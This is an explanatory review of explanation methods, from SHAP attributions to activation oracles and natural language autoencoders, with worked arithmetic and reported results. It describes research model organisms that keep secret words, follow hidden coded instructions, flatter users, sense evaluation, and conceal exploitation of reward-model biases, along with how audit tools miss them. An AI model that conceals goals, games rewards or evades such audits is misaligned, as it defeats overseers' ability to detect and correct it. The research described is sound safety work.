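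The study covers three weeks of data from one household, and DeepSeek-R1 was both a writer and a judge. But the problem with the scores doesn't depend on the sample. In a follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), Lukassen and colleagues gave explanations of the same high quality to language models standing in for non-expert readers. When judging how far off a forecast was, the stand-ins were right 41.7 percent of the time with SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2 percent when they also had the explanation. That difference could be due to chance, and the explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of the other four tasks. But unlike most applicants, language models can read a SHAP table, so explanations that don't help them might still help an applicant.

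### When the table misdescribes the model

A narrative that passes all these checks is still only as accurate as its table of attributions, which can mislead readers even when the software has computed the values exactly.

One cause is that features tend to go together. Suppose a model receives both debt ratio and postcode but ignores the postcode, and suppose people in the applicant's area have higher debts than average. Instead of filling in missing data from the whole reference group, some versions of SHAP use only people who resemble the applicant on the features already known. Knowing her postcode then lowers the expected score, because it is a clue to her debts. Say the average is 0.60, or 0.50 with only her postcode known, and 0.40 once her debt ratio is known, with or without the postcode:

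$$\phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.50 - 0.60) + (0.40 - 0.40)\big] = -0.05$$

If a feature attribution wrongly indicates that a person's postcode counted against her, a narrative faithful to that attribution would tell her so. She might then complain about discrimination by a model that did not use her address.

Filling in from the whole group, as in the loan calculation above, correctly gives the postcode a value of zero. But it also creates people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years at the same employer. The model has never scored anyone like that, so its outputs for them are more or less arbitrary, and those outputs go into the averages. A dishonest lender could train a model to behave well on these impossible cases and discriminate on real ones.

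The table also depends on the baseline, the reference group from the previous section, so it can change even when the model and the applicant's file stay the same. In the original example, her missed payment accounted for −0.15. If the lender compares her only with other people who have missed a payment, and their debts are spread in the same way as the original group's, the average is 0.52. Her missed payment then counts for zero, because everyone in the group has one, and her debt ratio accounts for the whole −0.29.

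The two tables answer different questions, so the letter has to name its comparison group. But naming the group doesn't stop the lender from choosing one that keeps an awkward reason out of the letter.

Some methods also partly solve the problem of correlated features. An analyst who wants to know what the model uses can replace a feature's value with values drawn from the whole group of people, while one who wants to know what a piece of information predicts can draw them from similar people. Analysts can also give related features one joint attribution, which avoids an arbitrary split between them but leaves the applicant unable to tell which one mattered.

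The most complete solution is to use a simpler model. Many traditional credit scorecards add up separate points for each feature. When SHAP fills in left-out features with values from the whole group, each feature's SHAP value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the group's average. The order of the features doesn't matter, and impossible combinations don't distort the values because the model scores each feature separately. The lender can also look up how many points a lower debt ratio would earn her.

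## Training a language model to answer questions about activations

A lender can replace a complicated credit model with a scorecard, but nothing that simple can replace a language model. If the lender used a language model to read applicants' emails and decide which cases to escalate, the lender would have no short table of features to explain, only the input text, the model's decision and the activations in between.

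One way to read those activations is with an activation oracle, which takes them and a question such as "Is the writer angry?" as input and answers in ordinary English. It is normally a copy of the target model with some extra training, so a lender couldn't build one for a random forest or a scorecard.

### One training example from start to finish

Training starts from texts with a known property. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) takes some of its texts from a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. One review, "contains no wit, only labored gags", is labelled negative.

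The target model first processes the review like any other text. A program copies the model's activation at one layer, say the 18th of 36, and at one position near the end of the text. The program picks the position at random from the last few, because the researchers found that an oracle trained on a single fixed position performed poorly on anything else.

The program then writes a prompt for the oracle:

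> Layer 18: ? Is this a negative review?

The first question mark is a placeholder for the activation. The oracle never receives the review itself.

As the oracle processes this prompt, it computes activations of its own. After its second layer, the program adds the target model's activation $v$ to the oracle's activation $h$ at the placeholder, having first stretched or shrunk $v$ to the length of $h$:

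$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5. If $v$ is (0, 20), the program shrinks it to the same length, giving (0, 5), and adds it to $h$ to get (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target model's activation but not its length.

Finally, the oracle gives every possible next word a probability. The correct answer is "Yes". If the oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30, the penalty is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. At a probability of 0.90, the penalty would be about 0.11. Training reduces the penalty by adjusting a small set of extra weights in the oracle, called an adapter. The target model doesn't change.

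The answer key describes the review rather than the target model, so the oracle gets the same credit for "Yes" whether the target model had registered the review as negative or had only stored the words "no wit" for the oracle to interpret. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, raises this problem in its summary of the project. A target model might pick up several clues about a user without ever concluding that the user is Irish, and an oracle could put the clues together itself and report the conclusion as the target model's.

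### From patching to LatentQA

Earlier methods did not use this training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, took an activation from one run of a model and inserted it into a run on a different prompt, either in a middle layer or in place of a word's embedding. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model looks up for a word before the first layer. The model then continued the text. This can work because the model already processes such lists, but it has not been trained to answer questions about them.

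Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this training in *LatentQA* (2024). They gave a model a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and saved activations from the conversation that followed. They then trained a decoder to use those activations to answer questions about the instruction. Other groups applied the idea to single tasks, such as describing what a model believes about its user.

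Pan and colleagues overwrote the decoder's own activation at the placeholder. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting after the second layer, the activations at those positions grew about 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to adding the inserted activation to the existing one. Their version for Claude Haiku 3.5 still overwrites the activation, but at the first layer.

### Tests far from the training data

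Karvonen and colleagues wanted an oracle that could answer any question, and they trained it on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle received the activations for some words in a text and had to guess the words just before or after them. These examples need no labelling because the text contains the answer. Another 336,000 were yes/no questions like the one about the film review, drawn from seven datasets on sentiment, verb tense, factual truth and similar properties. The remaining 64,000 came from LatentQA. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a target model with 8 billion weights.

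The main tests were very different from these tasks. One used 20 copies of Google's Gemma model that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to play a guessing game. Each copy gave hints about one secret word, such as "moon", but never wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues told a copy to reveal its word, saved its activations as it read that instruction, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma, and the word appeared nowhere in the prompt. The oracle named the right word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best existing tool that reads activations.

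In a second test, the target model followed coded instructions that it would not reveal. The oracle recovered 59 percent of the instructions, compared with 52 percent for the best other method that reads activations. It was easier in this test to get the instructions without reading activations, by having the model complete a sentence that began "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such auditing tests.

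Another experiment tested whether oracles could recover facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned models on the tastes of 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's tastes, such as their favourite food. Open models without oracle training answered about 5 percent of these questions correctly from the activations, and the trained oracles answered about 14 percent. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. These scores are low, but the oracles can't have got the answers by reconstructing the prompt, which contained only the name.

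### Ordinary models are harder to read

Fine-tuning a model to keep one secret can leave a strong trace in its activations, which may make them unusually easy to interpret. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (March 2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the published oracles mostly on an ordinary reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, as it worked through problems.

An automated judge classed 49 percent of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. The oracle often replied that the model was "uncertain about its calculations", which would fit almost any maths problem. Many of the more specific answers were made up. When the model was working on arrangements of plates, the oracle said the model was considering "the different arrangements of the letters in the word 'BANANA'". For a riddle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by two hens.

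The researchers noticed these mistakes because they had the problems in front of them, but a lay reader might see only the oracle's answer.

Correct answers can also be misleading. Most of an oracle's training consists of guessing nearby words, so it may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that. The researchers call this text inversion. For example, if the model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, anyone could have given that answer from the text alone. An oracle may also work out an answer from its own knowledge, so testers have to check that it needs the activations.

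Jakkli and colleagues designed several tests in which nearby text would not help the oracle. In one, the model was about to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the number. It repeatedly gave "10" and "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369. In another, they inserted the same neutral phrases into the model's reasoning about two versions of a problem, one complete and one missing a key fact. The model's activations on those phrases should differ between the two versions, but the oracle gave the same answer for both in 53 of 54 pairs.

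Some results were positive. In a test of only 15 questions, the oracle had to choose from four options why the model had stopped to reconsider. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a language model that read the same few words. The researchers also added a faint push towards pirate talk to the activations, and the oracle detected it before it showed in the model's writing. This fits their suspicion that oracles do well on fine-tuned models because fine-tuning adds a similar push.

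### Better training questions

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (June 2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, traced part of the problem to the training questions. LatentQA's questions are about details of a complicated instruction, and the activations may not contain those details. When they don't, training an oracle to answer anyway teaches it to guess.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new questions from the target model's own reasoning. It split a passage of that reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on those words. The first condition makes text inversion less rewarding. Sonnet can't read activations, so it had to use its judgement to decide whether a question met the second.

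The researchers made three other changes. For the word-guessing task, they replaced web text with text that the target model had written. They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and they doubled the strength at which the program adds the activations. In the earlier example, doubling the strength would change the sum from (3, 9) to (3, 14).

On AObench, a set of tests built by Bauer and colleagues, the average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, the largest single gain. They also made the oracle's answers more specific, which at first gave it more chances to be wrong. Doubling the strength then raised the score for avoiding inventions from 79 to 85 percent. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains as marginal in capability but substantial in ease of use. They expect natural language autoencoders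 to be a better starting point for oracles than guessing nearby words.

Oracles trained for individual tasks matched but never clearly beat linear probes, which are simple classifiers that each detect one property in an activation. An auditor with one fixed yes/no question might as well use a probe, which takes far less compute to run. The reason to use an oracle is to ask open questions, such as why a model changed its answer.

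### How the question shapes the answer

An oracle's answer depends on the wording of the question as well as on the activations. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models answered "No" to several kinds of yes/no question, almost regardless of the correct answer. An oracle might, for example, give "Yes" a probability of 0.30 when the target model is flattering the user and 0.10 when it isn't. It would then answer "No" every time and be right in half of a balanced set of cases, even though a threshold between 0.10 and 0.30 would classify every case correctly.

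In a test for such flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, the original oracle scored 50 percent on its plain answers. When scored on its answer probabilities, it had a 0.83 chance of ranking a random sycophantic case above a random honest one, where guessing would give 0.5. A person chatting with this oracle would see only the word "No", not the probabilities that help distinguish sycophantic cases from honest ones.

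Bauer and colleagues suggest that this explains the poor result for sycophancy in the March report. It can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues had already used the ranking measure and got 0.60 at best. But their test had only 20 prompts, so chance may account for some of the gap.

Leading questions are a related worry. "What is the secret word?" assumes that there is one, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. An auditor who asked this about a model that has no secret word might well get a word back. The nearest evidence is from the March test with missing facts, where the oracle reported missing information for 59 percent of complete problems. The test had no neutrally worded question for comparison, so the figure doesn't show how much the wording contributed. But together with the tendency to answer "No",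 the result suggests that the bias varies between questions, which makes it hard to correct for.

Auditors can reduce some of these effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then asking again with the two options reversed. The researchers averaged the results because oracles can be biased toward whichever option comes last. They also compared the scores for the two words instead of using the word the oracle produced.

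Choosing between differently worded questions is harder. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping test and used the one that did better on a separate set of prompts with known answers. An auditor investigating a real model has no prompts with known answers for the secret they are trying to uncover.

### Blind spots from fine-tuning

Bersia and Gaintseva (July 2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training the oracle on the activations of a suspect fine-tuned model can make it worse at answering the one question the auditor wants answered, even though this training seems sensible.

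One experiment used the secret-word game with five words. For the most readable group of fine-tuned models, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret in 94 percent of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so in 71 percent, and those trained on a model with the same secret in 35 percent. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but gave "moon" a much higher probability. The reverse was true of the oracle trained on a "moon" model.

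The oracle still contained the secret. A simple classifier could read it from the oracle's own activations, and removing the changes that training had made to the oracle's middle layers made the correct word more likely again. The oracle may have learned to leave the secret out because it was present in every training example but almost never part of the right answer.

The experiment used one type of model and artificial secrets. If the effect is general, an auditor should train the oracle on a version of the model from before it acquired the trait in question. That version may not exist if the trait developed during the model's original training.

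### A rival that needs no training

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether oracles do much more than recall passages that produced similar activations. They built a system called HARP that explicitly looks up such passages in a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents. Each activation is stored with the text around it. Given a new activation, a language model finds the most similar entries, reads their passages and proposes a theme, such as music. It then subtracts that theme from the activation and searches again for entries similar to what remains.

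HARP found more of the main concepts in a passage than an oracle did. It was also better at distinguishing a concept from closely related ones, with a ranking score of 0.86 against the oracle's 0.76. In a test of whether a model had come to assume that its user was male or female, HARP was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the oracle.

On secret words, the oracle scored 80 percent and HARP 73, counting related guesses such as "music" for "song", although the abstract also claims that HARP was better at extracting secrets. HARP used a single search per activation. Balasubramanian and Feizi take this as evidence that the oracle's success is mostly retrieval too. The result shows that retrieval would be enough for most of these cases, but not that the oracle relies on it.

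Some of the comparisons favour HARP. It did badly on summaries of US bills until the researchers added legal texts to its database, which had contained few, but the oracle got no equivalent extra training. Being able to add documents is still an advantage, because an oracle with the same gap would need retraining.

HARP also gives a non-expert something to check, whereas an oracle gives only its answer. Anyone can judge whether the retrieved passages are about music, though not whether the system searched and subtracted correctly. But HARP uses more computation per question, and its tools can only add, subtract and compare directions, so it will miss anything that the target model encodes in a more complicated way.

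### Choices for someone building an oracle

The best layer to read from differs between models. Karvonen and colleagues got better results on secrets when reading from halfway through the target model than from three-quarters of the way through. Bauer and colleagues did best at 62 percent of the depth, and better still when reading from five layers around that point. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that an oracle for a 27-billion-weight Qwen model was right about secret words 6 percent of the time when reading from halfway and 41 percent when reading from three-quarters. A builder therefore has to compare layers for each target model, using cases with known answers.

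Oracles usually answer better when given more activations. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to reconsider, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Fabrications also became rarer as they supplied more positions. The secret-word game was an exception in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, where one activation from the marker that opens the assistant's turn worked better than activations from the whole prompt. Users can try either approach with an oracle trained on both single activations and long sequences.

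The variety of training questions matters as well as their number. Karvonen and colleagues compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each. The model trained on the set that included the word-guessing task did better on most measures, even though that set contained fewer direct questions and answers. Training on the full million examples worked best. They also used about 20 wordings for each type of yes/no question.

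Builders also need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Torrielli and colleagues had four oracles rate their own confidence from 0 to 100, and the ratings were useless for all four. In one example, an oracle gave 100 to both a correct answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times with some randomness was much more informative. The correct answer came up in 75 percent of the samples and the wrong one in 10 percent.

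Bauer and colleagues used agreement between samples to filter answers about secret words. Single answers were right 47 percent of the time. When they kept an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, 94 percent of the kept answers were right, but they kept just 19 percent of answers. The filter therefore also discarded most of the correct answers, which may be acceptable for an auditor with thousands of cases but not for a person who wants one decision explained.

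If the builder can list the possible answers, scoring each one directly works even better. Supplying the 20 candidate words raised accuracy for every oracle that Torrielli and colleagues tested, and more than doubled it for some. But this method always picks an answer from the list, so it acts as a leading question if the true answer isn't there.

Resampling exposes only errors that vary from sample to sample. An oracle that predicts "10" for every arithmetic problem would probably give the same answer each time. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles with a blind spot were often confident in the wrong word, so resampling might not reveal those errors either.

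## Training an explainer by reconstruction

An activation oracle is trained on questions with known answers, but those answers describe the text the target model was processing, because nobody has correct labels for what an activation means. After the lender's email model processes a complaint, for example, its activation is a list of several thousand numbers that no expert could correctly describe.

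A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem by checking the description indirectly. One language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text. Another, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the text alone. The correct text is unknown, but the original activation is recorded, so a program can measure the reconstruction error and train both models to reduce it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

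### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt is an instruction to describe an activation, with a placeholder for that activation. The activation replaces the placeholder's embedding, so it enters the verbalizer before the first layer, as a word's embedding would. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

The reconstructor is also a copy of the target model, but it keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. After the reconstructor reads the passages, a program converts its activation at the last position into an estimate of the original activation.

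All activations are scaled to length 1. The training error, or loss, is the squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the estimate $\hat{h}(z)$ that the reconstructor makes from the text $z$, averaged over many activations and texts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2\,\big]$$

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

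$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\,\big]}$$

A system that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

In an example with only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from it is 0.50. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the first and (0.6, 0.8) for the second, each squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40, so the FVE is 1 − 0.40/0.50 = 0.20. If better texts let it return (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each squared error falls to 0.08 and the FVE rises to 0.84.

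The reconstructor learns directly from each error, as in ordinary training. The verbalizer chooses words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement instead. It writes several texts for the same activation, the reconstructor makes an estimate from each, and the program makes the texts with the smallest errors more likely in future. In the example, a text that led to (0.96, 0.28) would become more likely, and one that led to (0.8, 0.6) would become less likely.

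Nothing in this procedure requires the text to be true or even readable, and the two models could in principle develop a private code.

### Starting from guesses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both models a warm start because training fails when they begin as plain copies of the target model. Such a verbalizer has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read the beginnings of many documents and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what came next. For a passage about a Korean royal court that broke off in the middle of a book title, one feature was that the name of the dynasty had to be completed. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. The warm start alone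 gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude had only the documents, so its summaries were guesses about what the target model was computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases. Reinforcement learning can remove at least the crudest of them. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) ended every summary with a sentence demanding that Carthage be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence, then dropped it completely within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Zhang and Turner think it did so because the sentence took up some of the limited space without helping the reconstructor.

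During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's output close to the style it had after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the texts turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. With both the warm start and the penalty, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

FVE compares lists of numbers, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the text is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a text can identify an activation without explaining it. Chalnev was similarly cautious about his own system, whose texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates in 95.7 percent of cases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* quotes him as taking this mostly as proof that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

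### A planned rhyme

Anthropic researchers had already found that Claude Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes before it starts writing a line of verse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the method on the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers ran the verbalizer on the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times. It also contained many invented details, including the white jacket from the first section and a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt.

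Any language model can associate carrots with rabbits, so the verbalizer might have been guessing. To test whether the target model was using this information, the researchers edited the verbalizer's text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned each version into an activation. The researchers then rescaled the difference between the two activations and added it to the target model's activation at the line break.

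When this push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The push may have made words related to mice more likely, whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme. Another experiment in the study avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its standing instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the verbalizer's text so that even numbers were penalised. After the corresponding push, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit had only replaced words about reward with words about penalty. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended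 on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a message that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian, but the word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch. The verbalizer's texts already referred to Russian at positions before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

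They examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the texts mentioned the language it switched to well before the switch and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. They suggested that the model had detected faint cues and was treating the user as someone whose real language was not English.

This led the researchers to look for training conversations in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on them would learn to search English messages for signs of a foreign writer. The researchers later found training data like this.

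The NLA's explanation only had to be a good hypothesis here, because the researchers could look for evidence in the training data. An ordinary user who received the same text could not have checked it.

### An audit for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA helps when the auditor doesn't know what is wrong. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that an earlier project had given a hidden motive. The project first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that grade a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these systems, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The project then trained the target to act on 47 of the biases and conceal this.

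The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could question the target and use tools. To win, the auditor had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting biases in reward models; listing the target's odd habits was not enough. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the target's training data, while auditors without an NLA won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for examining activations. In a typical win, the auditor provoked an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found texts from the verbalizer that connected the habit to known biases of reward models.

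Even with an NLA, at least 85 percent of these audits failed, and the successes depended on choosing the right layer. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the target model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. When auditors could search the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

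It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its weights held the same knowledge of the fictional study. It might have recognised a chocolate recipe in the activations and filled in the rest from its own weights. This matters little to an auditor who wants to learn what the target knows, but a lot to someone who wants to know why the target gave a particular answer.

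### What it costs

For Google's Gemma-3-27B model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading every position in a 10,000-token conversation would produce about 5 million tokens of explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer conversations.

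Auditors read only a sample of positions, so they can miss important ones. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The researchers read the explainer's texts for 50 random positions in each response, and those texts revealed the suspicion less often than the model's own writing did.

People without such hardware can try the method through Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts NLAs for two open models. By default, each user can make 120 requests an hour through its programming interface, each covering up to 16 positions. At that rate, processing the 10,000-token conversation would take more than five hours.

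### How often the texts are wrong

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract, from each text the NLA produced, the claims that the document could confirm or refute, and to judge whether those claims were true.

General claims were more reliable than specific ones. Zhang and Turner report that 64 percent of the study's claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 percent for named people and things and 24 percent for details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the document. For example, an explanation of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentioned.

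The overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers had some reason to expect a decline, because deleting a true claim from a text generally harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But false claims related to the document helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. A claim that names the wrong king can still point the reconstructor towards the right dynasty, so training does little to discourage it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) lists other possible causes of invented details, including the explainer's tendency, as a language model, to produce details that a text is likely to contain.

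Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the texts for their themes. They also give more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring positions, because those were more likely to be true.

Confabulation got worse during training in two later studies of smaller open models. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, and the average plausibility of its claims fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end. They started another version on deliberately false summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, although less than 1 percent of its claims were plausible.

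Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used three judges to separate qualities that a single grade would mix together. All three were the same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but each received different information:

- The utility judge received only the explanation and answered questions from it. For example, it had to choose which of ten passages came next in the document, or predict whether the target model would answer a request or refuse.
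- The source-support judge received the explanation and the document, and marked each assertion as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- The writing judge received only the explanation and counted unclear, inconsistent or repetitive passages.

Lek and colleagues applied these tests to four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The utility judge chose the right continuation 97 to 99 percent of the time. But 76 to 93 percent of the assertions were unsupported or contradicted, and they took up more than half of the text.

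One example shows how both results can be true. A document said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and his real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A judge could tell that the document was about somebody's real name, even though all three names were wrong.

The writing judge found about two faults in each explanation. Even without these faults, the explanations would be hard for a non-expert to follow, because they keep the format of the warm-start summaries. The rhyme explanation, for instance, began "Limerick/poem structure with humorous punchline pattern".

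Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs for three open models to see how the texts changed. As reconstruction improved, both the share of bad assertions and the number of writing faults rose. The correlation between FVE and a combined index of the two ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 across the models.

| Study | NLA | What counted as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that the document supported the claim. | 64% for themes and 24% for details |
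| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on a smaller dataset | Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claim true of the document. It could give partial credit, and nonsense scored zero. | 21% after the warm start and 7.6% after training |
| Lek and colleagues | Four released NLAs for open models | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the claim in the document or inferred it, and quoted the evidence. | 7% to 24% |

These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies differ in their judges, documents and target models, and Lek and colleagues count an assertion as bad if the document merely fails to support it. Larger models may confabulate less, or the judge used to assess them may have been more lenient. It's equally unclear why the studies disagree about whether confabulation rises during training or stays flat.

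All three studies checked claims about the input text, not claims about the model's thinking, which are harder to check. The source-support judge skips claims about hidden computation, so the figures from Lek and colleagues do not show that more than three-quarters of what NLAs report about a model's thinking is false, and nobody knows what the true share is. The advice to trust themes and repeated claims also comes from tests on documents and may not apply to claims about thinking.

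### Giving credit for partial information

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor must produce a single guess. As a result, some true and informative texts earn no credit.

Their example has four equally likely activations, which point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Suppose the verbalizer writes "horizontal", which correctly rules out up and down. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. Without the text, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, and the average is still 2. No other guess of length 1 does better in either case, so the verbalizer gains nothing by writing "horizontal".

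Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added. Suppose the activation points right, but the noise has moved the copy to (0.55, 0.5), almost as close to up as to right. At the noise level in their example, the best guess without a text is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out up, so the best guess moves to about (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01, which means the verbalizer now gets credit for the word. In training, the program combines the errors from many noise levels, because a nearly clean copy reveals the activation without the text and a very noisy one adds almost no information.

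Flow-NLA reduced confabulation for all three models that Lek and colleagues tested. For Gemma-3-12B, 61 percent of assertions were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78 percent when the same team used standard training. The figures were 72 and 84 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and 73 and 81 percent for Apertus. Writing faults also became less common. The utility judge identified properties of the documents about as well with Flow-NLA as with standard training, but its predictions of the target's behaviour were slightly worse for two of the three models.

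Most assertions still lacked support. Flow-NLA never compares the text with the document, so it can still reward a false detail that helps narrow down the activation.

### Adding a judge of factual claims

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did use the document in training. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, then added a judge for 50 more. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the document and several continuations of it, and it rewarded texts whose claims matched them. This made claims about the documents substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the texts became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

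In an earlier attempt, the researchers had used a judge to penalise false claims throughout training, and the verbalizer learned to be vague. For example, given an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with a judge throughout described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university. That description is accurate but leaves out nearly everything specific, and it would score better on a test that counted only false claims. When the researchers used the judge only in the last 50 rounds, vagueness rose just from 3.2 to 3.6 on their scale.

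The judge's instructions for those last rounds were to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. Brief supervision may therefore correct only the claims that a reader can check, which could make the other claims seem more trustworthy than they are.

Bazzani and Mossing's improved verbalizer also receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted blend of activations from earlier positions. To process long transcripts with less computation, they tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and having the verbalizer describe the average. This helped reveal when the target had made up a result, because the signs were spread across the fabricated passage. It worked badly for secret words, which showed up mostly at a single position.

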